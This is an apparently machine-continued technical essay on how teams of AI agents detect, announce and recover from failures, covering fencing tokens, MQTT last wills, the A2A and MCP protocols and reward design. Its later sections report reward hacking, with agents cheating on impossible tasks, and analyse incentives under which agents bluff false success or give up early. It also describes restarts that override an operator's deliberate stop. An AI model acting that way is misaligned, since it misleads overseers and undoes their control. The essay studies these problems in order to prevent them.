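3. D claims the task, receives the number 34 and saves its prices under that number.
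4. C resumes and tries to save its own prices under number 33. The server has already processed a request numbered 34, so it refuses.

The server needs no information about whether C crashed or whether anyone suspected it had. Burrows describes the same method in Chubby and reports that it takes only a few extra lines of code.

However, a server that only compares the numbers it has received will still accept C's write if it arrives before D's first write. If D has already read the file by then, D will overwrite C's changes without having seen them. D can prevent this by registering its number with the server before it reads anything.

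Many outside services, such as a payment company, cannot check the team's numbers. For these cases, Chubby can hold a task back for up to a minute after its holder goes silent, so that late requests can arrive before the next claim. If the holder gives the task up normally, it is free immediately. Burrows calls the delay imperfect, since a request may take longer than a minute.

The team could also check the numbers itself, at a gateway that all outgoing requests must pass through. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents whose only connection to the outside was a gateway, which passed their requests on to a shared database and code repository. A similar gateway could refuse requests from agents that have lost their claim.

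The numbers need a reliable source. A counter on a single machine stops if the machine fails, and separate counters on several machines can fall out of sync. Kleppmann therefore expects that generating the numbers requires a consensus algorithm. Chubby, which uses one, usually runs on five machines and needs at least three of them working.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

Tokens don't prevent the double payment if C paid while its claim was still valid. C's payment under number 33 and D's later payment under number 34 are both legitimate, so both pass the token check.

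*Idempotent* operations help here because they have the same effect whether agents perform them once or several times. Setting a price to $1,200 is idempotent, but raising it by $100 is not. A payment becomes idempotent if the request carries a unique reference and the payment service makes only one payment per reference. If D sends the reference C used, the service returns the result of C's payment and doesn't charge the account again.

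This fails if C and D use different references, which is likely if each model makes up its own. The host program should derive the reference from the task, for example "market report 12, data license", so that any agent working on the task sends the same one. The service must also keep each reference for longer than a takeover could last. A reference can stop a second email to a supplier, but comparing the text can't, because two language models will rarely write the same email.

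A similar check can keep agents from overwriting each other's changes to a file. In Chubby, a program can make a write conditional on the file's version number, so the write fails if another program has changed the file since the first one last read it. An agent whose write fails then has to read the new version and merge its own changes into it.

### Checkpoints

A replacement agent has less work to do if it can continue from a checkpoint, a saved record of progress, instead of starting over. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a change to the company's service for running long tasks. At first, each agent's model-calling program, files and history shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, all the work was lost. From outside, engineers couldn't tell a failed container from a software bug or a lost network packet.

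Anthropic's engineers then moved the history to a log outside the container and separated the program that calls the model from the container where its tools run. If that program crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event. A container failure is no longer silent, because the model receives an error message, as it would from any failed tool, and can request a new container.

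Even with a log, D may wrongly conclude that C never paid, because C can crash after paying but before recording the payment. C's host should therefore record the intended payment and its reference before sending the request, and record the result afterward. If D finds an intended payment with no recorded result, it has to ask the payment service whether the payment went through. Checkpoints also preserve mistakes, so if C saved outdated prices, D would build on them.

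### Supervisors and retry storms

In the programming language Erlang, a process called a supervisor restarts other processes when they fail. According to *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of the Erlang manual, a supervisor can restart only the failed process, all the processes it manages, or the failed process and those that started after it. The last two options suit processes that depend on one another. For example, if B had built its comparison on C's lost data, restarting C alone might leave B and C inconsistent.

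By default, a supervisor allows one restart in five seconds. If a process fails more often, the supervisor stops all its processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it has to handle the problem. The limit exists because a process may keep dying for the same reason, and without a suitable limit, a supervisor can restart it ten times a second until someone intervenes.

Limits at different levels multiply. If a supervisor allows ten restarts and the one above it also allows ten, a broken process may restart 100 times before the system gives up. Teams of language-model agents can have the same problem. Suppose C's host tries each request up to three times, C tries each step up to three times, and the coordinator assigns the task to up to three workers in turn. A broken service then receives 27 requests for the same step.

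When many agents retry at once, they can keep an overloaded service from recovering, which engineers call a retry storm. Retries also count toward any rate limit the team shares. Agents can reduce the load by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so that they don't all try again at the same moment. A shared count of attempts for each task would also keep the agents' separate retry limits from multiplying.

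Restarting helps only if the cause of the failure was temporary or specific to the failed process. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, by Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's creators, explains that a second machine protects against a hardware fault, but a second copy of faulty software has the same fault. If the price tables were too long for C's context window and D runs the same model on the same assignment, D will probably fail too.

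A replacement can also run short of the same resources as the original agent. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A replacement on that machine would have competed for the same resources. For the team of 1,000, they gave each agent its own virtual machine. Before trying again, the coordinator should likewise change something related to the suspected cause, such as the provider or the size of the task.

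### What the replacement doesn't know

A new language-model agent has only the information in its instructions and what it can look up. In Carlini's project, every new session started without context and spent significant time getting oriented, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date. When stuck, agents often also kept a list of failed approaches, which saves a successor from repeating them.

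A complete log would preserve more, but it may not fit in the replacement's context window. Summaries are shorter, but Anthropic warns that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. The summary "38 of 40 prices are done" would omit that C had rejected one retailer for listing prices without tax, so D might add that retailer back. Anthropic's service keeps the full log outside the context window, where an agent can read any part of it.

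Large teams of agents need shared records even when no agent crashes. Anthropic used the Prove2Me platform to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). A later team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform, using an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

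Mathematical work is unusually easy to take over. A computer checks every finished proof, so a successor doesn't have to trust what the previous agent reported, and proving the same statement twice wastes only computing time. A successor taking over a half-finished negotiation with a supplier does have to trust the previous agent's report, and repeating a step can do more harm than wasting computing time.

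The replacement may also miss a late message from the agent it replaced. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that placed group orders for several users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. A similar block could make D read a late "payment complete" message from C before paying.

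### Recovery in Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature in which a lead agent creates teammates and assigns them tasks. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes several ways the work can stall and what users should do about them.

| Problem | What happens or what Anthropic advises |
|---|---|
| A teammate's turn ends with an error from the model's provider | The teammate automatically sends the lead the error text |
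| A teammate stops after an error instead of recovering | The user gives it new instructions or creates a replacement |
| A teammate finishes but doesn't mark its task as complete, so dependent tasks stay blocked | The user checks whether the work is done, then updates the status or has the lead remind the teammate |
| The lead declares the work finished too early | The user tells it to keep going |
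| Two teammates edit the same file and overwrite each other | The user gives each teammate different files |

The first problem is no longer silent, but a person has to notice most of the others. Anthropic advises against leaving a team of agents unattended for too long. The third problem is also a case of false suspicion, because a replacement agent would redo work that already exists.

A replacement teammate gets the project's general instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history, so the lead has to use the prompt to explain what the previous teammate did. Nobody can replace the lead, because the feature doesn't let a teammate take over that role.

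If a teammate is waiting to retry a failed request to its provider, a reminder or any other message makes it retry immediately. This is useful if the provider has recovered, but a lead that messages ten waiting teammates during an outage would cancel the delays that prevent a retry storm.

### When an operator has stopped the agent

C may also be silent because an operator stopped it on purpose, and restarting it would then undo the operator's decision.

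Erlang's supervisors use the recorded reason for a process's exit to tell a deliberate stop from a crash. A supervisor always restarts a "permanent" process, never restarts a "temporary" one, and restarts a "transient" one only if the recorded reason is something other than a normal finish or a shutdown. Elixir, a newer language built on Erlang, has the same three settings, which are described in its manual, *Supervisor behaviour*. If an operator kills a transient process in a way that looks like a crash, the supervisor will start it again.

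Some systems for language-model agents don't make this distinction. The loop in Carlini's project starts a new session whenever the previous one ends, whatever the reason. In Claude Code, a user can stop a teammate by pressing a key. But if Claude later in the same session messages a teammate that is no longer running, the software restarts the teammate with any saved conversation and delivers the message. Anthropic mentions no exception for teammates that the user stopped. A lead that asks a silent teammate for its results, as most models in UnCoBench did, could therefore restart an agent that the user had stopped.

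To prevent this, the software that restarts agents should check a record of deliberate stops, which teammates can read but not change. The record also has to show whether the operator stopped only the agent or also its task. D may continue the task if the operator stopped C for using too much memory, but must not if C was buying data that the company had decided not to buy. A coordinator that knows only that C is gone would have D make the same purchase. Messages that announce a stop can spread this information faster, but the record is still available if a message gets lost.

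The operator also needs to block requests that C sent before it stopped. If C holds number 33, the operator can raise the task's number to 34 at each resource without assigning 34 to anyone. Any late request from C then fails, and nobody can continue the task until the operator releases the task.

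## Who can announce a failure, and what teammates owe each other

An operator who stops C can record the reason, but most failures don't involve an operator. In those cases, the coordinator has to learn about the failure from C itself, the host that runs C, or a teammate. The table shows what each could report.

| What happened to C | C itself | C's host | A teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its process crashed | Nothing | The crash, and often the error | That C doesn't reply |
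| Its machine lost power | Nothing | Nothing | That C doesn't reply |
| A database query hangs | Nothing until the query returns | That C has made no progress | That C doesn't reply |
| Its context window is filling up | That it may not finish | How full the window is | Nothing |
| Its prices are out of date | The problem, if it checks the dates | Nothing | The problem, if it has another source |

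### When the failing agent makes the announcement

C can announce its own failure only if it is still running, has detected that something is wrong and can still send a message. Kraishan found that language-model agents overlook many wrong values that look plausible, so they often don't detect the problem.

Schlichting and Schneider introduced a way around this in *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983). To other processors, a fail-stop processor appears to report its own failure, but the failing program doesn't have to write the report. Schneider's later version runs two copies of the program and halts them if their writes differ. The storage processes that order the halt also set *failed*, a variable that any other processor can read, to true.

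Once *failed* is true, the storage accepts no more writes from the two copies. Even if a faulty copy keeps running after the order to halt, it can't change anything the other processors can read, so the announcement stays true. A timeout doesn't guarantee this. Schneider notes that if processors rely on timeouts and their clocks are not synchronized, two of them may disagree about whether a third has halted, which can be disastrous if it hasn't.

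This takes a lot of hardware. To keep five fail-stop processors running despite one failure, a designer needs a sixth as a spare. If each of the six had its own two processors for the program and three for storage, the total would be 30. Schneider reduces the number by letting the storage processes share machines.

In *A Performance Study on the Signal-On-Fail Approach to Imposing Total Order in the Streets of Byzantium*, Inayat and Ezhilchelvan (2006) pair processes so that each checks the other's output. The pair signals a failure if a check fails. The design assumes that the two partners never fail at the same time.

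Each partner can hold a failure notice that the other signed in advance, since a crashed partner can't sign one. If one crashes, the survivor adds its own signature and sends the notice. No outsider can forge a notice with both signatures. A faulty partner could send one without cause, but the notice would still be true because the pair contains a faulty member.

Both designs compare outputs. With language models, they would have to compare individual fields, as in voting, because requiring identical wording would halt a healthy agent almost every time. Two copies would still agree on an outdated price if both read it from the same database.

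### A last will, left with a server

MQTT, a messaging standard for connected devices edited by Banks, Briggs and colleagues, lets a program write its failure notice in advance. Programs using MQTT exchange messages through a server, and a program can give the server a *will message*, often called a last will, when it connects. According to Solace's *MQTT Control Packets*, which reproduces part of the standard, the server must store the will and publish it after the connection closes, unless the program disconnected normally.

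Suppose C uses this to protect the price task:

1. C connects and leaves the will "Connection to C lost, price task unfinished, notes in the shared folder". It promises the server a sign of life at least every 60 seconds and asks for a 30-second delay before the server publishes the will.
2. C's machine loses power at 9:04. The server allows one and a half times the promised interval, so it closes the connection by 9:05:30.
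3. C doesn't reconnect, and the server publishes the will by 9:06.

If only C's process crashes, the operating system normally closes the connection immediately, and the coordinator gets the will at about 9:04:30. The delay prevents alarms over short outages because, as HiveMQ explains, the server doesn't send the will if C reconnects before the delay ends.

A normal disconnect can hide a failure. If C's program runs into an error, gives up and disconnects normally, the server deletes the will and nobody is told that the prices are unfinished. The MQTT committee at OASIS, which publishes the standard, therefore added a way to disconnect deliberately and keep the will. An agent that stops with work unfinished should disconnect this way.

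The will is part of the connection request, so C can't update it without reconnecting. For that reason, it should point to a progress file instead of describing the progress. It should read "connection lost" rather than "C has failed", because the server detects only the state of the connection. After a network fault, C may still be running and about to pay for the data license. If C's model is stuck but its host keeps the connection alive, the server won't publish the will.

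Erlang's runtime system sends a similar notice, and the failing process doesn't have to prepare for it. One process can monitor another and receive a message with the reason when the monitored process ends. If the connection to the other machine breaks, the reason given is "noconnection", and the monitored process may still be running.

### Suspicions that the suspect can refute

A teammate can report that agent C is silent even when C and its host are both gone, but C may only be slow. In SWIM, a protocol in which group members ping one another at random, a suspected member can refute the suspicion. Each member has a number that only that member may increase. If B reports "C, number 4, is suspected", C can answer "C, number 5, is alive". This answer overrides every suspicion about number 4, including any that arrive late. Once the group has declared C failed, C can't reverse the declaration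 with a higher number.

C can refute a report only if it receives the report and can answer. A language model in the middle of a long tool call can do neither. Its host could answer for it, but that would show only that the host is running.

A peer may also lie, so if up to *f* agents may be Byzantine, the coordinator needs reports from *f* + 1 agents. The reports also have to come from separate observations. If B repeats what A told it, the coordinator may count two witnesses when there was only one, so each report should state which agent made the observation, when, and how.

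### What the current agent protocols provide

Two open standards now cover much of how language-model agents communicate with tools and with each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. The latest version of MCP, announced in July 2026, no longer keeps a session open between an agent and a tool server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

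| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that a task can't be finished | "Failed" or "rejected" | "Failed" for protocol errors only; tool errors count as "completed" |
| Progress reports | Possible, at no fixed interval | Optional for ordinary requests, not supported for long-running tasks |
| Time limits | None in the definition of a task | Recommended for every request, with no length given |
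| Canceling a task | The agent tries, but may not succeed | The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent mark a task as rejected even after starting it, if it finds that it can't or won't continue, so C has a standard way to give up. If C crashes instead, the task state definitions don't make anyone responsible for changing "working" to "failed". A task's status has fields for the state, a message and the time of the last change, but none for when the next update is due.

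By default, a request to an A2A agent returns only when the task ends or needs further input. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for twenty minutes of research. If C goes silent, the coordinator's request stays open until some other software closes it.

The A2A specification also warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection and reconnects may miss some of them. If C only writes "I can't get the prices" in a message, the coordinator may never see it, so C should also change the state of the task. The coordinator can also register a web address to receive updates. C must try to deliver each update at least once but may stop trying after repeated failures, so the coordinator still has to check the task's state from time to time.

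MCP has an extension for long-running tool calls, in which the server returns a task that the client checks later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol. If the tool ran but reported an error, the task counts as "completed" and the error appears in the result. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, describes this as a clearer separation between two kinds of error. However, a coordinator whose software checks only the status would record a failed price search as finished.

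An MCP task can have a lifetime, after which the client may give up on it and the server may mark it as failed. This is close to a guarantee of when silence will count as failure, but the server can change the lifetime or set none.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for all MCP requests. A progress report may restart the clock, but a maximum wait should always apply so that a faulty server can't keep a client waiting forever. The Model Context Protocol documentation allows a server to send progress reports at any frequency or not at all, so their absence is not evidence of a problem unless the server has promised to send them.

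The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the ping, a message used to check whether the other side was responding. Now any copy of a server can answer any request, so a reply from one copy would not show that another copy was still working on C's query.

The revision also removed the option to resume a broken connection. If the connection breaks during a request over the web, the server must act as if the client had cancelled the request, and the client has to send it again under a new number. If the request was to buy the data license, the purchase may already have gone through before the cancellation, and the new number doesn't identify the second request as a repeat. Both requests therefore need to carry the same payment reference.

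Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* also gives silence a fixed meaning. When a client checks which version of MCP a server supports, it assumes that a server on the same machine is an older one if it doesn't answer. This guess is fairly safe, because the client then tries the older way of connecting, which a dead server won't answer either.

### Joint commitment and the duty to tell

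The protocols give C ways to report a failure but rarely require it to use them. Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* (1991) that acting as a team includes a duty to tell teammates about a failure. They contrast a convoy, whose drivers rely on one another, with ordinary traffic, whose drivers may head in the same direction and avoid one another without committing to travel together.

Their definition builds on *mutual belief*. A team mutually believes something if every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end. Let *p* be the team's goal and *q* its reason for pursuing that goal. For the market report, *p* might be that the report is finished and *q* that the client still wants it.

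A member has a *weak goal* to achieve *p* if one of two things is true:

- It doesn't yet believe that *p* is true, and it wants *p* to become true.
- It has concluded that *p* is already true, can never become true or no longer matters because *q* is false, and it wants the whole team to mutually believe this.

A team has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve *p* if it meets three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
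2. They mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each of them keeps *p* as a weak goal, and they mutually believe that this is so.

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition of a weak goal, if C alone discovers that nobody can get the prices, it may stop working on the report, but it must then pursue the new goal of making sure the others know. This avoids a problem with two simpler definitions. If every member had to keep working toward *p* until all of them mutually believed it was impossible, C would have to keep pursuing a report that it believes nobody can finish, which it can't sincerely do. If each member could simply drop the goal upon concluding that it was impossible, C could leave without telling the others, and A, B and D would carry on with a report that can't be finished.

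A skeptic could object that Cohen and Levesque build the duty into the definition instead of deriving it. Their best defense is that team members rely on one another, and B can't sensibly wait for C's prices if C might leave without telling anyone. This defense seems convincing when B's work depends on C's, but it is weaker when four workers write independent sections, because a worker who quits then wastes little of the others' effort.

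The definition also concerns the whole team's goal, so if D could look up the prices too, C's failure wouldn't make the report impossible, and C would have no duty under this definition to mention it. *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems Using Joint Intentions* (Jennings, 1995) closes this gap by also committing members to a shared plan. A member that finds that a step can't be carried out, or has gone wrong, has to inform the others.

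Mutual belief is hard to reach if messages can get lost. Suppose C reports that it can't get the prices and the coordinator confirms. The coordinator doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived, so C would have to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of confirmations produces common knowledge, the stricter counterpart of mutual belief, when the network may lose any message. Cohen and Levesque require only that C pursue mutual belief, which can rest on reasonable assumptions. In practice, C could repeat its message until the coordinator confirms it, and also write it to a record that everyone can read.

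The theory is little help with a sudden crash, because the duty begins when C reaches a conclusion, and a crashed agent can't reach one. But an agent that takes its commitment seriously can foresee that it might crash, so it has a reason to leave a notice with a server beforehand.

### When a message costs more than it saves

If every member announced everything relevant to the shared goal, a large team would spend much of its time reading announcements. For language-model agents, each announcement also uses tokens and takes up part of the reader's context window. Tambe (1997) addresses this problem in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, which describes STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules for simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players.

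Tambe built STEAM partly because earlier simulated pilots, which had only coordination rules written for specific situations, kept failing in unexpected ways. In one mission, a scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area because the others had crashed or been shot down. It scouted ahead anyway, then waited indefinitely for the others. In another, a commander ended an engagement early and flew home without the rest of the company.

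STEAM starts from joint commitment but has an agent speak only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let τ be the probability that the teammates don't already know a fact, *M* the loss if the team acts without knowing it, and *K* the cost of telling them. If the team gains *B* when everything goes well, speaking is worth *B* − *K* and staying silent is worth *B* − τ*M* on average. The agent should therefore speak if

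τ*M* > *K*.

Suppose C discovers that it can't finish, and a ten-minute delay would cost the team $20. If it costs one cent for the coordinator to read C's message, C should send it unless it is at least 99.95% sure that the coordinator already knows. Telling all the members of a 1,000-agent team would cost $10, so C should do that only if there is more than a 50% chance that the team would otherwise lose the $20. C should therefore generally tell the agents that depend on it rather than the whole team.

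In Tambe's tests, teams that used this rule sent far fewer messages than teams that always announced. But the rule depends on estimates that a failing agent may get wrong. If C wrongly assumes that its host has already reported the error, it estimates τ as close to zero and stays silent. Even if every agent has heard about the failure, the team may not react, as in most of El Kandoussi's baseline runs. For failures that could do serious harm, a designer could require an announcement every time, so that the decision doesn't depend on C's estimates.

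### Withdrawing from joint work, and watching those who don't report

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) describe a broader duty in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. In their view, people who work together have an agreement, often unspoken, to support coordination and prevent breakdowns, which they call the Basic Compact. A member who intends to drop out must signal this to the others, even if the shared goal is still within reach. C would therefore have to report that its budget had run out even if D could take over.

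The agreement also covers members who stay but become less predictable. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to the hospital who turns on the emergency blinkers so that others know not to expect normal driving. A worker could similarly warn its teammates that its database is responding slowly or that it has lost part of its notes. Klein and colleagues draw on research about human teams and don't test whether software agents do better with such signals.

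Kaminka and Tambe (2000) doubt that agents can rely on reports alone. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, agents observe what their teammates do, infer which part of the plan each one is carrying out, and check whether this fits the team's plan. Suppose a simulated pilot misses the landmark that marks the landing site and keeps flying. It can't report the mistake because it doesn't know it made one. But if it sees its teammates land, it can conclude that at least one agent, possibly itself, has gone wrong.

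An observed action can have several explanations, so Kaminka and Tambe examined how much monitoring is needed to detect failures. A central observer had to monitor every agent and still had to accept either false alarms or missed failures. When each agent instead compared its own plan with those of a few key teammates, the agents could detect all coordination failures without false alarms. This guarantee covers only disagreements about the plan, so a mistake shared by the whole team would go undetected because the agents' plans would still match.

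A software team can watch messages instead of movements. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system that inferred the state of a team of agents, running on machines across the United States, from their routine messages to one another. It performed about as well as human experts. For the market report, software could follow C's tool calls and detect that C had stopped searching for prices before finding all forty. However, both methods depend on knowing the team's plan. Language-model agents often change their approach as they work, so an unexpected action may be sensible.

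### Six candidate norms

These mechanisms and arguments suggest six norms that designers could build into agents or train them to follow:

1. Announce before stopping. An agent that expects to stop or can't finish tells those who depend on it, gives the reason and says where it saved its work.
2. Promise a next-update time. Each status report includes a time by which the next one will arrive, even if the work isn't finished by then.
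3. Lodge a notice in advance. Before starting, the agent leaves a message that a server will send if the agent disappears.
4. Label partial work as partial. An incomplete result lists what is missing.
5. Report a silent peer as suspected, not as failed. The report gives the observation, such as "C has not answered two requests since 9:20".
6. Never treat silence as consent. An action that needs approval waits for an explicit yes.

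| Norm | Faults it covers | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce before stopping | Stops that the agent can foresee, such as a full context window or an exhausted budget | One message, and some capacity held back to write it | A sudden crash leaves no time |
| Promise a next-update time | Crashes, hung tool calls and lost messages | Regular messages, and a timer at both ends | An agent stuck in a loop can keep renewing its promise |
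| Lodge a notice in advance | Crashes, power failures and lost connections | A server that keeps running when the agent doesn't | The agent writes the notice before it knows what will go wrong |
| Label partial work as partial | Incomplete output that looks finished | A list of required items, and a check against it | The agent may miss a gap, and the label doesn't reveal wrong values |
| Report a silent peer as suspected | Silence of any cause, with less harm from false suspicion | Further checks, and a slower takeover | The peer may be mistaken or lying |
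| Never treat silence as consent | Reviewers that have crashed or never received the request | A reply from every reviewer | One silent reviewer can block the work |

The value of a promised update depends on how reliably healthy agents keep their promises. Suppose there is a 2% chance that C crashes before its next update is due. If a healthy C misses 1% of its promised updates, there is a 67% chance that a missed update means C has crashed. If it misses 10%, the chance is only 17%. The host should probably send the updates, because Carlini's agents couldn't tell time, and it should include the number of prices found so that each update shows C's progress as well as that it is running.

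A promised update also resembles a lease, but it doesn't affect who may act. If C misses its 9:25 update, the coordinator has a good reason to investigate, but C still has permission to buy the license. To hand the purchase to D, the coordinator also needs a lease or a numbered token.

Labeling partial work addresses the most common cause of silent failure in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but current protocols offer little support for it. In A2A, an agent that sends a result in several pieces can mark the last one, but this shows only that the transmission is complete. C could mark the last piece of a table that has only 38 of 40 prices, so to report the gap it would have to list the two missing products in the result itself or in the free-form data attached to it.

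The norm on suspicion affects what other agents do next. If B reports that C has failed, the coordinator may give the license purchase to D immediately. If B reports two unanswered requests, the coordinator still has to decide whether that justifies a takeover, and C has a chance to answer. Every agent might report a suspicion without any of them acting on it, so the team needs to agree in advance who decides on a takeover and by when.

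The norm on consent is stricter than the theory requires, because silence can be reliable when it comes from a silent choir, a group in which more agents would have objected than could have crashed. But this works only if messages arrive on time and the limit on crashes holds, and language-model teams can rarely count on either. A less strict norm would require explicit approval only for actions that the team can't undo. The coordinator could then save a draft of the report without waiting for C, but would need C's approval to publish it or pay for the license.

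## Training agents to announce failure

A host program can send heartbeats, and a server can publish a last will, without the language model. But only the model can report that it is unsure of a price or cannot find a way to finish its task, and it may have learned in training that such reports earn less reward than a confident answer. Developers can change what training rewards, although this affects only what an agent does while it is running.

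### What training can reach

Suppose worker C detects a problem. The price database has denied it access, its budget is almost gone, or it can't tell whether a price is for this year's model. Training can teach C to report the problem instead of submitting a table that looks finished.

C can't report that it has copied old prices if it hasn't noticed. It would first have to learn to notice such errors, for example by comparing dates. The checking instruction that Kraishan tried made no difference.

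Training can't make C send a message after it crashes, but it can affect what C does before then, such as saving its notes, and how the coordinator responds to C's silence.

Instructions seem to work better when the agent already has the information it needs. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers impossible coding problems, which an honest agent would report it can't solve. The model cheated on 37.5% of them by default and on 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. But in a similar test with impossible tasks on a computer screen, the same kind of instruction raised Claude Opus 4.6's cheating rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

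### How much an honest report should pay

A simple calculation shows how training can push an agent toward hiding failures or toward giving up. Suppose C earns 1 point in training when the coordinator accepts its section as done, and *r* points for an honest report that it failed. If C falsely claims to be done, a check catches it with probability *d*, and C then loses *c* points. On average, a false claim is worth

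(1 − *d*) − *dc* = 1 − *d*(1 + *c*).

Training favors honest failure reports if their reward, *r*, is greater than the expected reward for falsely claiming success. Suppose an undetected false claim earns 1 point, a detected one loses 1 point, and the checks catch 40% of false claims. Then *r* has to exceed 0.2, and with no reward for honest reports, training would reinforce bluffing.

If the payment is too high, however, C can do well by reporting failure without trying. Suppose an attempt costs C *e* points, perhaps as a charge for the tokens it uses, and succeeds with probability *s*. If C reports honestly whenever it fails, trying is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* − *e*, while giving up immediately is worth *r*. Trying therefore pays only if

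*s*(1 − *r*) > *e*.

With a 30% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, *r* has to stay below about 0.67. The table shows the average points for each strategy.

| Payment for an honest report | Bluff without trying | Report without trying | Try, bluff after failing | Try, report after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.34** | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 | **0.48** |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.34 | 0.76 |

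If the reward for announcing failure is 0.1, C does best by hiding its failures, and if it is 0.8, by giving up early. Only a reward between 0.2 and 0.67 avoids both errors, and such a range exists only if *d*(1 + *c*) is greater than *e*/*s*. If the checks caught just 10% of false claims, C would report failures honestly only for a reward above 0.8, but it would stop trying at 0.67. Developers would then need to catch more than 17% of false claims or set the penalty above 2.3 points. A heavy penalty would also punish C for an honest "done" when a check wrongly rejected its work.

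Tasks also differ in difficulty. With *r* at 0.4, C tries only if its chance of success is above 17%. If a finished section is worth 1 point to the team, C should try whenever the chance is above 10%, so it wrongly skips tasks with a chance between 10% and 17%. Developers could reward a failure report only if C's log shows a real attempt, though C might then learn to fake one.

Now suppose C is unsure whether it succeeded. It thinks its section is correct with probability *p*, and the checks never reject correct work. Claiming to be done is then worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*(1 + *c*). With *r* at 0.4, C does better by reporting a problem only if *p* is below 25%. A worker that is 70% sure its prices are wrong would still do better by claiming to be done.

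To make C announce failure whenever its prices are more likely wrong than right, the reward for announcing failure has to be 0.6. To make it do so whenever it is less than 90% sure, the reward has to be 0.92, but C would stop trying at a much lower reward. A choice between "done" and "failed" is therefore a poor way to find out about an agent's small doubts.

### Training on injected tool failures

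Agents can also learn from examples of how to handle a failure. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) started with recorded runs from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. It inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed replies, cut each run off at the failure, and had GPT-5 write a better continuation. Depending on the failure, the agent in the continuation might retry the call, switch tools, or stop and report the problem.

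The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on more than 50,000 of these runs, giving extra weight to the text that described the recovery. When the trained agent encountered an error, it could also look up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follow the response recommended for it.

The recommended responses reflect the tradeoff between hiding a failure and giving up early. If a server refuses permission, the agent should stop and report the refusal without retrying. If the server has an internal error, the agent should retry with longer and longer waits, and report failure after three or four attempts. In the calculation above, a refusal makes *s* almost zero, so retrying is never worthwhile. If a retry loses the agent 0.02 points and has a 50% chance of working, it is worthwhile unless *r* is above 0.96.

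The table gives the results for one of the models, Gemma-3-12B. The last column shows how often the agent avoided presenting a failure as a success.

| Version | Recovered from the failure | Did not claim false success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.75% | 29.00% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 32.76% | 68.37% |
| Trained on failures, no lookup | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| Trained on failures, with lookup | 89.68% | 82.55% |

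The paper's abstract gives the highest recovery rate as 89.86%. The agent also took more steps, averaging about 3.2 per task instead of 2.1.

Training on failures clearly improved recovery, even without the lookup. The evidence that it made agents more honest is weaker. Without the lookup, the model trained on failures claimed false success slightly more often than the one trained only on successful runs. The same was true of two of the other three models. Much of the improvement in honesty may therefore come from learning to use tools at all, and from having the right response available at the right moment.

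GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery actions. This could favor agents that had learned GPT-5's way of responding. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the agents handled unfamiliar errors well, but the recovery rates given for those errors match the main results, so it is hard to tell how far the training generalized. Many failures came with explicit error messages, which agents notice more easily than wrong values. The agents also worked alone, so the experiments don't show whether they would report a failure to a teammate.

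### Paying for honesty in a separate report

If C has to choose between the reward for "done" and the reward for honesty, developers have to balance the two. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this choice. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

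A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. C could then earn its point for "done" and still earn more by admitting that two prices are missing, so a large reward for honesty no longer encourages it to stop trying.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

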